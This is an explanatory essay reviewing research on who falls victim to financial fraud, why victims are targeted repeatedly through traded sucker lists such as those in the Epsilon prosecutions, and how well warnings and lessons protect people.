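The fraud victims in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a major 2026 review by Yaniv Hanoch, Stacey Wood and three other psychologists, include a journalist who took a call about her Amazon account, a dentist who answered a call from a number listed as the local police's, and a retired engineer who was told he had to marry his new girlfriend so that she could receive an inheritance. They are more varied than the common stereotype of an old person who lives alone, trusts strangers and is losing her memory. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* uses these cases to illustrate how indiscriminate fraud can be. But because one can find a victim of almost any description, testing the stereotype requires knowing how often fraud succeeds with each kind of person.

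### Do older people fall for fraud more often?

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 1 in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment, or 5.6 percent, falls victim to financial fraud each year. Gallup found a very similar figure, 6 percent, among adults of all ages. The two figures use different definitions of fraud, and all 12 studies behind the estimate for older people had a moderate or high risk of bias. Still, the comparison gives no sign that older people fall victim much more often.

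In *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023) note that people in their 70s and 80s have much larger losses in complaint data than younger people, but are less likely to report being defrauded at all. They may have more savings to lose, pay the same fraudsters repeatedly, or fail to recognise or admit some frauds.

According to *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation* (Norris, Brookes and Dowell, 2019), Ross, Grossman and Schryer (2014) challenged the stereotype that older people fall for fraud more often. They described six ways in which age might expose people to exploitation, including slower thinking and greater trust, but warned that being more vulnerable doesn't necessarily mean being defrauded more often. Older people also had some protection, such as being less likely to handle money online. That protection has probably weakened since.

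DeLiema (2018) cites a 2013 survey in which older Americans were more likely to receive fraudulent offers and more likely to lose money when they did. But Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026) reports on a research review that concluded victims are often younger, better educated and more financially sophisticated than people assume. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) say in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that researchers have reached no consensus.

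Part of the disagreement may come from treating fraud as one thing. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* describes a 2017 survey of about 51,200 American adults that counted seven types separately, including investment, employment and charity fraud. Each type targets people in a particular situation. Only job-hunters will pay for a fake job, while a caller who asks about Medicare wants people old enough to have it. Government impersonation made up 40 percent of the 8,402 complaints that a US Senate fraud hotline for older people received between 2015 and 2020. So young and old people could fall victim equally often, but to different types of fraud.

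### A fake call about Social Security

Fraud surveys depend on victims noticing the deception and admitting it. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by staging a fraud. In late 2021 they posed as an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people around Chicago, whose average age was nearly 86. They used letters, emails and phone calls from a live agent to claim there was suspicious activity on the file behind each person's Social Security and Medicare benefits. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know about the experiment, which an ethics board had approved.

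The agent spoke to 203 people. Ninety-seven were sceptical and gave no personal information. The other 106 either talked to the agent without suspicion or gave personal information. They made up 16 percent of everyone contacted, but 52 percent of those who spoke to the agent. Nearly 5 percent of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The agent was after information, so we can't tell how many would have sent money.

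| | Never spoke to the agent (441 people) | Sceptical (97) | Went along (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Loneliness (higher is lonelier) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Trust (higher is more trusting) | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Financial literacy (percent correct) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Scam awareness (1 to 7, lower is better) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Share with dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |

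The people who went along knew less about finance and scams than the sceptics but, contrary to the stereotype, were not significantly older, lonelier or more trusting. When the researchers left out everyone with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained statistically significant. The experiment included no young people, so it can't show whether a 30-year-old would have done better than an 80-year-old.

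### Being contacted and being convinced

A person loses money to fraud only if a fraudster reaches her and then convinces her. Her exposure is how often fraudsters reach her, and her susceptibility is how likely each attempt is to succeed. Most surveys count losses, which depend on both.

An invented example has three groups of 1,000 people. People in the first group are at home all day and get 40 fraudulent calls each a year, while people in the second are out at work and get ten. In both groups, each call has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, and each success costs the victim $1,000. People in the third group are also at home, but each call is half as likely to convince them.

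| Group | Calls per person | Chance that a call succeeds | Expected total loss | People who lose at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 10 | 0.5% | $50,000 | 49 |
| At home | 40 | 0.5% | $200,000 | 182 |
| At home and more cautious | 40 | 0.25% | $100,000 | 95 |

The people at home lose four times as much as the people at work, although they are no easier to fool. Even the cautious people at home lose twice as much. Someone who saw only the losses might conclude that people at home are gullible or, if most of them are retired, that old people are gullible.

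Asking people whether a fraudster has ever approached them doesn't fully solve this. In the 2013 survey that DeLiema cites, more than 80 percent of adults had received a potentially fraudulent offer. Everyone in the invented example has received one too, yet the people at home are still nearly four times as likely as those at work to have lost money "when targeted". A fair comparison needs the number of times each person was approached, which people can't report accurately because they don't notice every approach.

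In the staged fraud, a difference in exposure hid a difference in susceptibility. Of the 82 participants with dementia, 15 (18 percent) went along with the call, hardly more than the 16 percent among everyone else. But the agent spoke to only 19 of the people with dementia, so 79 percent of those reached went along, compared with 49 percent of the other people reached. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and people with dementia seem to have been much easier to convince but harder to get on the phone.

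Some habits increase exposure to fraud. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues surveyed 934 people whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams (*Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, 2024). Those who answered calls from unknown numbers, talked with telemarketers or opened all their mail had fallen victim more often. These habits may also partly reflect susceptibility, since a person who enjoys talking with telemarketers may be easier to persuade once a conversation begins.

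Researchers can hold exposure constant by showing everyone the same offers. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, asked people aged 60 and over to rate the credibility of six scams, including a sweepstake and a Medicare fraud. However, these ratings can't distinguish good judgement from general distrust, because someone who would also throw away an honest letter from their bank could correctly rate all six scams as not credible.

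### Ageing and cognitive decline

Cognitive decline has better support as a risk factor than age alone. In *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*, Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2014) found that declining cognition predicted fraud victimisation. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* reports an experiment in which researchers sent unsuspecting adults simulated phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password). It links greater vulnerability to the combination of older age, lower cognition and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

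The relationship between cognitive decline and vulnerability to scams may not be a straight line. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* found no difference in average vulnerability scores between older people with and without cognitive decline. Among those with decline, people with better cognition scored as more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that people with more serious decline may have trouble understanding the situation. A person has to follow a story about a frozen account to believe it. But the study measured vulnerability by questionnaire, and the people with dementia who spoke to the fake government agent mostly went along. A target may not need to understand much to give a patient caller a few digits.

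### Personality and circumstances

Researchers have linked falling for fraud to many other traits and circumstances, but the findings are hard to combine. Norris and colleagues found 34 usable studies of the psychology of internet fraud, 21 of them mainly about personal characteristics. The studies measured such different outcomes that the team could not calculate an average effect for any factor.

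Some evidence links low self-control, which includes acting on impulse, to falling for fraud. In a telephone survey of 922 people that Norris and colleagues describe, people with low self-control were more likely to have fallen victim, as were people who shopped online more. Low self-control probably affects how people respond to an offer, while shopping online exposes them to more offers.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. It made no detectable difference in the fake Social Security call, but the lonelier people among the 934 known victims had been defrauded more often. Both results could be right, because a fake romance offers company and a two-minute call about benefits doesn't. Everyone in the survey of known victims had already lost money, so it can't show whether loneliness makes a first loss more likely. Being defrauded might also make people lonelier, if they become ashamed or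 quarrel with relatives about the money.

It is also unclear whether financial strain comes before or after the fraud. FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* (2025) lists financial fragility among the characteristics associated with victimisation, along with age, race and financial literacy. People who are behind on the rent may be more tempted by a promised prize, but they may also be behind because they have just lost $5,000 to fraud. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's survey found that victims reported more trouble from negative life events than non-victims did, but people who have lost their savings may remember the rest of the year as worse than it was.

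Gamble and colleagues found that people who were overconfident about their financial knowledge were more likely to have been defrauded. They also compared victims with similar people who had not been defrauded, and found that the victims became more willing to take financial risks afterwards. Victims surveyed after a fraud might therefore seem drawn to risk even if they were as cautious as anyone else before it. The review article *The Scams Among Us* describes the findings on risk-taking and personality as mixed.

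Researchers need to measure people before anyone defrauds them, then follow them for years, to separate the causes of being defrauded from its consequences. DeLiema and Sur (2022), in *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, say little such research exists. They used repeated measurements from the same ageing study as the fake-call experiment to simulate seven years. In their model, raising people's psychological well-being reduced susceptibility more than raising their financial and health literacy did. But the people who went along with the fake call had almost exactly the same average well-being as the sceptics, so an intervention that reduces susceptibility in the model may not make people more likely to hang up on a scammer.

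### Are 20 percent of people especially vulnerable?

The Office of Fair Trading's *Why people fall victim to scams* (2009) said that up to 20 percent of the British public could be particularly vulnerable to scams. The figure comes from a report by the University of Exeter psychologists who also analysed scam letters for the agency. They gave a range of 10 to 20 percent, "depending on how it is assessed".

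The range seems to be based largely on how many people said they had responded to a scam before. The psychologists posted 10,000 fake prize-draw mailings with a questionnaire and received 947 usable replies. Of those who replied, 15.5 percent said they had responded to a scam before, and they expressed more interest in the fake prize draw than the others did.

This is weak evidence about the whole public. Half the mailings went to people on a commercial list of postal-lottery players, and more than nine in ten recipients sent back nothing usable. If people who had answered a scam were twice as likely as others to return the questionnaire, the true share of recipients who had answered one would be about 8 percent. Answering a scam once also doesn't make someone permanently vulnerable, since she may have been contacted more often than others or during a bad month.

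The psychologists also asked people how they felt about a scam they had received or answered. Victims admitted more readily than non-victims to every kind of error in judgement, including ones that scammers rarely exploit. The psychologists therefore described victims as generally easier to persuade, even though some had done well in business or the professions. But the comparison included only about 35 victims and near victims, and many non-victims had probably thrown the scam letter away without reading it, so they had few feelings to report.

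The mailing experiment shows why we should be careful with people's own explanations. Half the recipients saw the researchers' covering letter first, and they said they would be more likely to respond when the prize was larger. The other half saw the fake prize draw first, as they would in a real scam, and the size of the prize made no overall difference. People evidently do not know very well what would persuade them. Victims looking back on why they paid may not know either, and knowing the outcome may also affect their explanations.

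### Why knowing the field can raise the risk

The Exeter psychologists concluded that victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam. People who had played real lotteries and prize draws seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, and people who knew something about investing seemed more likely to fall for investment fraud. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with 25 victims and five near victims, so it suggests a pattern but doesn't show how strong it is.

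This helps explain why investment and lottery victims differ. A fake lottery letter is unlikely to interest someone who never enters a draw, while an investment fraudster needs someone with savings and enough interest in markets to keep listening. The NASD Investor Education Foundation found that investment victims scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance. People with money to invest have more reason to learn about finance and more offers to consider, so the knowledge itself might not have made them easier to defraud.

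Partial knowledge can also mislead people. One man told the Exeter psychologists that he had been asked to pay to collect a Spanish lottery win. He believed that lotteries did not tax winnings, so he asked why he owed anything. A supposed bank manager replied that residents of Spain would not have to pay. The man did not know enough about Spanish law to judge this answer, and it seemed feasible. He had doubts all along, and his sons and the Spanish embassy told him it was a scam, but he made further payments and lost more than £5,000 in total.

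In the fake Social Security experiment, participants who knew more about finance did better, which seems to contradict this. But the agent's story gave them little chance to use what an investor or lottery player knows. General financial knowledge may help people notice that a request is odd, while familiarity with a particular field makes an offer in that field seem normal. Nobody has properly tested this explanation, and overconfidence could also account for some of the difference.

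### How well can anyone pick victims in advance?

The fake government call gives a rough idea of how well researchers can predict who falls for fraud. Suppose we pick at random one person who went along with the call and one sceptic, and guess that the one with lower financial literacy went along. If the scores follow a bell curve, we would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Guessing by scam awareness would work about as well, while guessing by age or loneliness would barely beat chance. Combining several measures might improve accuracy, though not by much if most of them add little.

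Even a much better test would miss most victims. Suppose 6 percent of people lose money to fraud in a given year, and an especially vulnerable 20 percent are three times as likely to do so as everyone else. About 13 percent of the vulnerable group would then lose money that year, compared with about 4 percent of the others. A test that identified the vulnerable group perfectly would still miss 57 percent of victims, and 87 percent of the people it flagged would lose nothing that year.

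In a commentary on the 2026 review that the Association for Psychological Science quotes, Jacob Stanley and David Smith argue that researchers should stop relying on fixed profiles of "at-risk" people and study how people, surroundings and technology combine to create "exploitable moments". In the missing-cat case, for example, a personality test would probably not have identified the woman as an easy target, and the same call a month earlier would have made no sense to her. Such moments are hard to study because researchers would have to be watching when one occurred.

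Fraudsters prefer some targets to others. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* describes an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to keep scammers talking. The scammers favored a character who wrote like an older widow over younger characters. This shows whom they hoped to find, but not that widows are more likely to pay.

A fraudster does not need to predict well who will fall for a scam if likely victims identify themselves by replying. In the fake-call experiment, 12 of the 17 people who called the agency complied, compared with about half of the 186 who answered a call from the agent. With so few callers, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits Herley's model. Past victims are also more likely than other people to show interest in a new scam, and fraudsters can buy their names.

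## Why are people who have been defrauded targeted again?

People who have lost money to fraud are much more likely than others to lose money to it again. *Winning and losing*, a study based on interviews with three older British victims, cites a 2006 Office of Fair Trading estimate that a victim had a 30 percent chance of falling for another scam within 12 months. The agency's figure for all British adults was about 6.5 percent a year.

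Surveys are a poor way to count repeat payments. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* surveyed households that had recently posted money to fraudsters, yet 34.6 percent of respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some may have been right, since a spouse could have sent the money. Respondents still reported an average of 7.6 frauds.

Fraudsters keep records of their victims. The US Postal Inspection Service seized the customer databases of four mail-fraud businesses, two selling fake psychic readings and two promising sweepstakes or lottery prizes. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) linked the databases and found 1.38 million American victims, who had sent $347 million between 1999 and 2018. About 62 percent had paid more than once, and the average was nine payments. The 9 percent who paid more than 20 times lost an average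 of $1,771 each and supplied 62 percent of the money, while those who paid only once supplied 3 percent. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) counted 10,000 people who had each paid between 82 and 562 times.

Victims paid more often over time, but each payment stayed small. Sweepstakes victims sent about $24 the first time and much the same after that. Victims of psychic scams sent $20, then $32, and only slightly more after that. On average, the second payment came 201 days after the first, while payments after the twentieth were 20 days apart. A $25 cheque is unlikely to alarm a bank or a relative, even if it is the fifth that month.

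Much of the repeat fraud came from businesses writing again to their own customers. Eighty-one percent of victims appeared in only one database, and they had paid that business four times on average. They may also have paid other fraudsters whose records nobody seized.

Some households kept paying for many years. Over 17 months in 2021–23, postal inspectors intercepted payments from 2,857 usable addresses, and 70 percent of those addresses were already in the databases, whose records end in 2018. The databases hold roughly one victim for every hundred US households, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the 70 percent figure probably overstates the share of victims who keep paying that long, because inspectors were more likely to intercept an envelope from a household that paid often.

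### Were they always at risk?

Some people may have been at higher risk all along, in which case the first fraud only revealed it. Or the first fraud may have raised the risk by putting the victim's name on a list or changing her circumstances. Criminologists call these the "flag" and "boost" explanations.

Victims can have a high rate of repeat fraud even if the first fraud is only a flag of existing risk and doesn't increase it. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 50 people have a 60 percent chance of losing money to fraud in any year and the other 950 have a 4 percent chance. About 68 people lose money in the first year, 30 from the small group and 38 from the large one. In the second year, about 20 of those 68, or 29 percent, lose money again. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the British figures.

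Now suppose everyone starts with the same 6.8 percent chance, and a first loss raises it to 29 percent. The repeat rate is the same as before, so we can't use it to decide which explanation is right. But if fraudsters keep up the same effort, the first population will again have about 68 victims in total in the second year, and the second population will have about 83.

To detect that difference, researchers would have to follow people from before their first loss, include those who never pay, and count the letters and calls each person gets. The seized databases contain only people who paid. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) points out that they also omit solicitations that got no reply. So when *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) reports that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9 percent more likely to pay again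 than victims in their 50s, it is unclear whether the older victims were easier to persuade or just received more letters.

The shrinking gap between payments could come from averaging over different people, even though it looks like a boost. The 201-day figure includes everyone who paid at least twice, but the 20-day figure includes only those who paid more than 20 times. At one payment every 201 days, a victim would need 11 years to reach the twenty-first, so most people who got that far were probably paying quickly from early on. A fairer comparison would track how the gaps change for each person.

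Exposure to scams is probably only part of the explanation. Everyone in the Exeter psychologists' comparison received a fake prize draw, and past victims were more interested in it than other people were. But the psychologists studied these victims only after their first loss, so we don't know whether they had always been so interested.

Risk can also change for reasons unrelated to earlier frauds. One woman in *Winning and losing* was getting scam mail before her husband died, but she became seriously involved only some time after his death, because it took her mind off her grief.

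Data brokers' records might allow a better test. If a broker ranks households by how likely they are to respond and sells a client the top 25,000, household number 25,001 is almost as likely to respond as number 25,000 but gets no letter from that client. Comparing the losses of households just above and just below the cutoff over the next few years would show how much being on the list adds to those losses.

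Both explanations are probably partly right. List sellers look for households that are already likely to respond, and selling the lists exposes those households to more fraudsters.

### How a name reaches the next fraudster

A sucker list is a traded list of people who have already responded to a fraud or paid money into one. Some of the best evidence on how the trade works comes from the prosecution of Robert Reger and David Lytle, who worked at Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) describes a unit that sold names to businesses that advertised by post.

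A new client generally paid Epsilon and handed over its customer records. Epsilon combined these with records from other clients in the same industry to predict which households would respond to the client's letters, then emailed the client a link to their names and addresses. Epsilon could choose from a database of 100 million US households, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*.

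Fraudsters could use their own records to sort people by what they would pay for, how much and how often. The two psychic businesses also learned their customers' ages by asking for dates of birth, supposedly to give a more accurate reading. Sorting by type of scam was worthwhile because only 10 percent of the victims in the seized databases had paid into both psychic and prize scams.

Epsilon's lists included both past victims and people its model identified as similar to them. The Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* explains that some of the data came from legitimate clients, including charities. So a woman who had only ever mailed donations to a charity might start getting letters from an astrologer claiming to have had a vision about her.

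The indictment traces one person, identified as R.H., from list to payment. In June 2016, an Epsilon employee emailed out consumer data that included R.H.'s details. That August and September, R.H. posted four cheques in five weeks, three for $20 and one for $30. The cheque numbers run from 1030 to 1068, so R.H. may have written more than 30 others in the same period, though the indictment does not mention them.

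It also gives no price per name, but we can estimate what one was worth. Lytle described a client who took $20 from each buyer and sent back 50 cents' worth of paper and postage. If each letter cost another 50 cents to send, a reply would earn the client $19 and an unanswered letter would lose him 50 cents. By Herley's rule, he should write only to people with more than about a 2.6 percent chance of replying. A name with a 5 percent chance would be worth about 47 cents to him, and more if the person paid more than once.

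A fraudster who buys such a list can expect people he has never met to open a stranger's letter, take a certain kind of story seriously and post a cheque, although he has no idea why any of them would. The woman who gets the astrologer's letter doesn't know that the list exists. The letter says she has been specially selected, which is true only in the sense that software selected her.

The prosecutors did not show how much better these lists worked than cheaper ones. According to *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, one client bought nearly 100 lists and used the data to defraud more than 218,000 people of $23.7 million. Of those people, 12,000 paid more than 20 times each. Another client stopped mailing within about three months, and Lytle joked that its first mailing must have disappointed or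 "they went to jail," and that it was "all the same."

### The cases against the data companies

The Justice Department brought criminal cases against two companies and several individuals.

| Who | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Fritz Kessler, former Epsilon vice president | 2018 | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail fraud. |
| Epsilon | January 2021 | Agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. |
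| KBM Group, another marketing company | June 2021 | Agreed to pay $42 million, including $33.5 million for victims. |
| Reger, senior vice president, and Lytle, business development manager | May and September 2024 | A jury convicted both. The court sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. |

Yuma News Now's *Justice department files cases against marketing company and executives* gives the KBM figures. KBM and Epsilon both signed deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company pays and changes its practices. Epsilon admitted that its staff knowingly sold fraudsters lists covering more than 30 million consumers between 2008 and 2017. By September 2024, more than 200,000 victims had received $122 million of Epsilon's money, roughly $600 each.

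Reger and Lytle appealed. Konieczny (2026) reports in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* that the judges heard the appeal in January 2026 and questioned the conspiracy charge against the former business manager.

The indictment suggests that shutting down a fraud doesn't stop the trade in its victims' data. In November 2014, a federal court ordered one of Epsilon's astrology clients to stop committing mail fraud. Less than a year later, Lytle offered another potential client data modelled from that client's victim lists.

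### Offering to get the money back

In a recovery fraud, someone offers to get back money that the victim lost in an earlier fraud. The recovery callers on the American police tapes used few persuasive tactics, perhaps partly because a caller who knows about the first fraud doesn't have to find out what the victim wants or whether she will send money to a stranger.

A second fraudster who has the first one's records may know the date and amount of the loss and the story the victim believed. The victim would expect only a bank or an investigator to know these things, so knowing them makes him credible, much as one surprising detail makes a psychic credible.

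Realising that the first offer was a fraud gives a victim little protection, because the fraudster who calls offering to recover the money agrees that it was. A bereaved woman in *Winning and losing* still believed that she had won some money and that criminals had then "somehow got involved". A man claiming to be a criminal investigator told her that he was looking into the scam and persuaded her to send him much of her paperwork, which made it harder for the real police to investigate.

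Some unexpected offers to return money are real. The compensation scheme for Epsilon's and KBM's victims was set up to pay as many as a million people, and it notifies them by post. Someone who has never heard of either company could easily mistake the letter for a recovery fraud. But the two companies had to pay for the scheme's administrator, according to the Justice Department's *Consumer Data Victim Compensation*, so victims have no reason to pay anyone a fee. A demand for money in advance is therefore a better warning sign than the offer itself.

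### What investigators do with the lists

Investigators can also use fraudsters' records to find victims. The Justice Department used past payments to fraudsters to identify several hundred thousand people for the compensation scheme.

Postal inspectors also intercept envelopes addressed to fraudsters. The inspectors normally return the payment with a yellow return-to-sender sticker and no explanation, according to Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*. RTI International's *Combatting Mail Fraud Against Older Americans* reports that people who sent cash or money orders do get a letter and a brochure about fraud, but returning their payment can take more than a year. Someone who pays every 20 days would mail about 18 more payments in a year. The interceptions depended heavily on one contractor at JFK Airport in New York, and inspectors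 caught far fewer envelopes when that job was vacant.

Contacting victims sooner seems to help somewhat. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a series of warning mailings reduced the share of households that paid again within four months by five percentage points, from about 29 percent.

It is less clear whom an agency with a small budget should contact first. Among households in the trial that received no warning, 32 percent of those already in the old databases paid again within the four months, compared with 9 percent of those with a single known payment. Contacting the first group could prevent more payments soon, but contacting the second might keep people from forming a habit of paying.

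Some victims are hard to stop even after the authorities have explained the fraud to them. All three people in *Winning and losing* were still dealing with scam mail in some way when the researchers interviewed them. One man had posted £5 that morning, but one woman was now collecting the letters for her local trading standards office, which used them as intelligence.

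## Do warnings and knowledge of tactics protect people?

The US Postal Inspection Service spent more than $50 million on fraud prevention over ten years, according to Langton and colleagues. It put up billboards, sent speakers to senior centres, visited victims at home and backed a television series about a mail scam. Like most organisations that do this work, it could not properly check whether any of it stopped people from paying.

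A warning is meant to give the target a more accurate picture of the fraudster, though it doesn't change what the fraudster knows about the target. Psychologists have several theories about when warnings help.

### What knowing about persuasion might do

Persuasion knowledge is what a target knows about persuaders' aims and tactics and how to cope with them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), where they argued that people build up this knowledge throughout their lives and use it alongside what they know about the product and the seller. It can change how they interpret what a persuader does. A shopper may enjoy a salesman's compliment on her coat until it occurs to her that he compliments everyone, and then she hears it as part of the sale. She may still buy something, because coping with persuasion doesn't always mean resisting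 it.

To use what she knows about sales tactics, a customer first has to suspect an ulterior motive, and she needs some attention to spare. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that people who played the customer in a sales encounter were less suspicious of flattery than onlookers were, unless the seller's motive was obvious.

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a manipulative message, along with its refutation, so that they resist the real one. William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He chose beliefs his subjects had probably never heard challenged, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who read a few arguments against the belief, with rebuttals, held on to it better under a later attack than people who had read only arguments in its favour. They also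 resisted arguments they had not seen before. McGuire's view was that learning the belief could be attacked had motivated them to defend it.

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade or deceive them. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told teenagers that they would hear a talk on why teenagers should not drive. Those told ten minutes ahead were less persuaded than those told just before the talk, presumably because they had time to think of counterarguments. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, a Japanese study of scam prevention, argues that a warning works only if people think about it carefully.

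These theories make different predictions about a call from someone pretending to be from a bank's fraud department. Persuasion knowledge should help the target little, however much she has, because she doesn't think anyone is trying to persuade her. It should help more at a timeshare presentation, where she knows she is being sold something. Forewarning should help if she has heard about fake bank calls and has time to remember this. If inoculation theory is right, practising on a harmless fake call should protect her better than a description of one, and some of the protection should carry over to callers with a different story.

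### Who the warning is for

People can learn how a trick works and still assume it works only on others. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues studied this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish advertisements with real experts from ones with fake experts, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. In their first experiment, the lesson made the advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. In the second, the lesson also worked on new advertisements and still worked days later outside the laboratory.

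The third experiment tested whether students needed to see their own weakness. The experimenters told some students that they were vulnerable to advertisements with fake experts. They had a second group rate an advertisement with a fake stockbroker and then look back at their answers. They told this group that anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing had been fooled. Only the second group clearly resisted fake experts afterwards.

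Past victims of fraud are not hard to fool, so being fooled is not enough to teach people. A demonstration works only on someone who accepts it. The students learned the truth within minutes, without losing anything, from people who had no reason to hide it. A fraud victim may have lost her savings, and the fraudster has probably given her another explanation, which may be one reason so few of Shadel and Pak's investment victims acknowledged the fraud.

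Someone has to tell a victim that she was fooled, preferably without making her feel stupid. Langton and DeLiema advise people who work with older victims to be firm about the risk of replying again, but to avoid blaming them and to explain how powerful the fraudsters' tactics are. This seems compatible with Sagarin's result, since a victim can more easily accept that she was fooled if she also hears that most people would have been.

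### Warnings by telephone

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an early trial in which volunteers reached 119 people by telephone. They warned some about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television programmes. Within five days, a caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on them, and the warned group was significantly less susceptible.

The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014), describes a larger version with 895 people whom the Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Older volunteers from an AARP call centre warned some of them about the scam they would later face and others about a different scam. A control group got no warning. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang and said that the person qualified for a federal stimulus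 grant and that her company would help with the application for a fee of $279.

Warnings about the same scam and about a different scam both reduced the share of people who accepted without hesitation. Those warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different one more often voiced doubts but accepted anyway. Doubts were weaker protection than refusal because a real fraudster could answer them, as the callers in the missing-cat case did.

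The same-scam warning worked after two weeks but not after four, while the different-scam warning still worked after four. This is hard to explain, because a warning about the same scam should help at least as much as a warning about a different one. Dividing 895 people by type of call and length of delay leaves at most about 150 in each group, so chance may explain some of the pattern. The trial also measured whether people agreed to receive a package with an invoice in it, not whether they lost money, and some who agreed would presumably have thrown the invoice away.

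### Warnings by post

The postal trial that cut repeat payments by five percentage points measured what people did when real fraudsters wrote to them. Langton and colleagues took addresses from which someone had recently mailed money to a fraudster and randomly assigned each to receive nothing, one letter from the Postal Inspection Service, or the letter and a "Be a Fraud Fighter" brochure followed by four more mailings at two-week intervals. The letter said that someone at the address had paid into a scam and might hear from other scammers. The later mailings included a tabloid newspaper, a leaflet about who the scammers were and a thank-you card. Inspectors then spent four months recording which addresses appeared on newly intercepted payments.

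After the researchers removed addresses that could not receive mail, 2,253 remained. The five-point drop came from the full series of mailings. The single letter lowered the share that paid again by only about two points, which could be due to chance. Langton and DeLiema describe the full series as reducing risk by 22 percent, but the raw counts give 18 percent. The Postal Inspection Service would need to send the full series to about 20 households for one fewer to pay during those months.

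The mailings seem to have stopped some occasional payers but not frequent ones. Among households with a long record of paying, the share intercepted paying exactly once fell from 17.7 percent in the control group to 11.7 percent in the group that got everything. The share that paid twice or more was 13.9 percent in both. This is only suggestive, because Langton and colleagues found no significant difference in how many times the groups paid. If the pattern is real, it matters because frequent payers supply most of the fraudsters' money.

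The researchers had expected the materials to work best on households with only one known payment. Eight of the 90 such households in the control group paid again, compared with six of 92 in each of the other groups, but these are far too few repeat payers to tell whether the materials helped. The trial also can't show how long the effect lasts, because some of the mailings were still arriving while the inspectors were counting.

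In a later survey, about a third of the respondents who had been sent the letter remembered it. (The report's text gives 60 percent, but according to its own figures that is the share who did *not* remember.) Some respondents had worried that the letter was fake, which was sensible because it came unexpectedly in an official envelope addressed to "Postal Customer".

### A three-minute lesson for everyone else

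Most people who see a fraud warning are not known victims. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested lessons on a representative panel of 1,976 American adults. One group watched a three-minute video about five tactics: promises of huge returns, fake expertise, claims that other people are investing, urgency, and small favours. Another group read the same material, and a control group got no lesson. Everyone then said how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and an honest one from a large brokerage.

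Three months later, half of the people who had taken a lesson received it again in the other format. Six months after the start, the researchers retested 1,780 of the participants on the old offers and some new ones.

| Willingness to invest (1 to 10) | No lesson | One lesson | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight afterwards | 5.4 | 3.0 (text), 3.2 (video) | |
| Honest offer, straight afterwards | 5.1 | 4.5 (text), 4.8 (video) | |
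| Fraudulent offers, after six months | 5.8 | 5.6 (text), 5.7 (video) | 5.2 |
| Honest offers, after six months | 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.6 |

The large immediate effect is the least surprising result, because people had just learned five warning signs and the researchers had picked fraudulent pitches that showed several of them. Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect. People who had also received the reminder were still somewhat warier than the control group, but their last lesson was more recent than the others', so we can't tell whether having two lessons helped or just having one within the past three months.

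Even with the reminder, people were more willing to invest in the fraudulent offers than in the honest ones. A fraudster can promise any return because, unlike a brokerage, he doesn't have to describe a real product.

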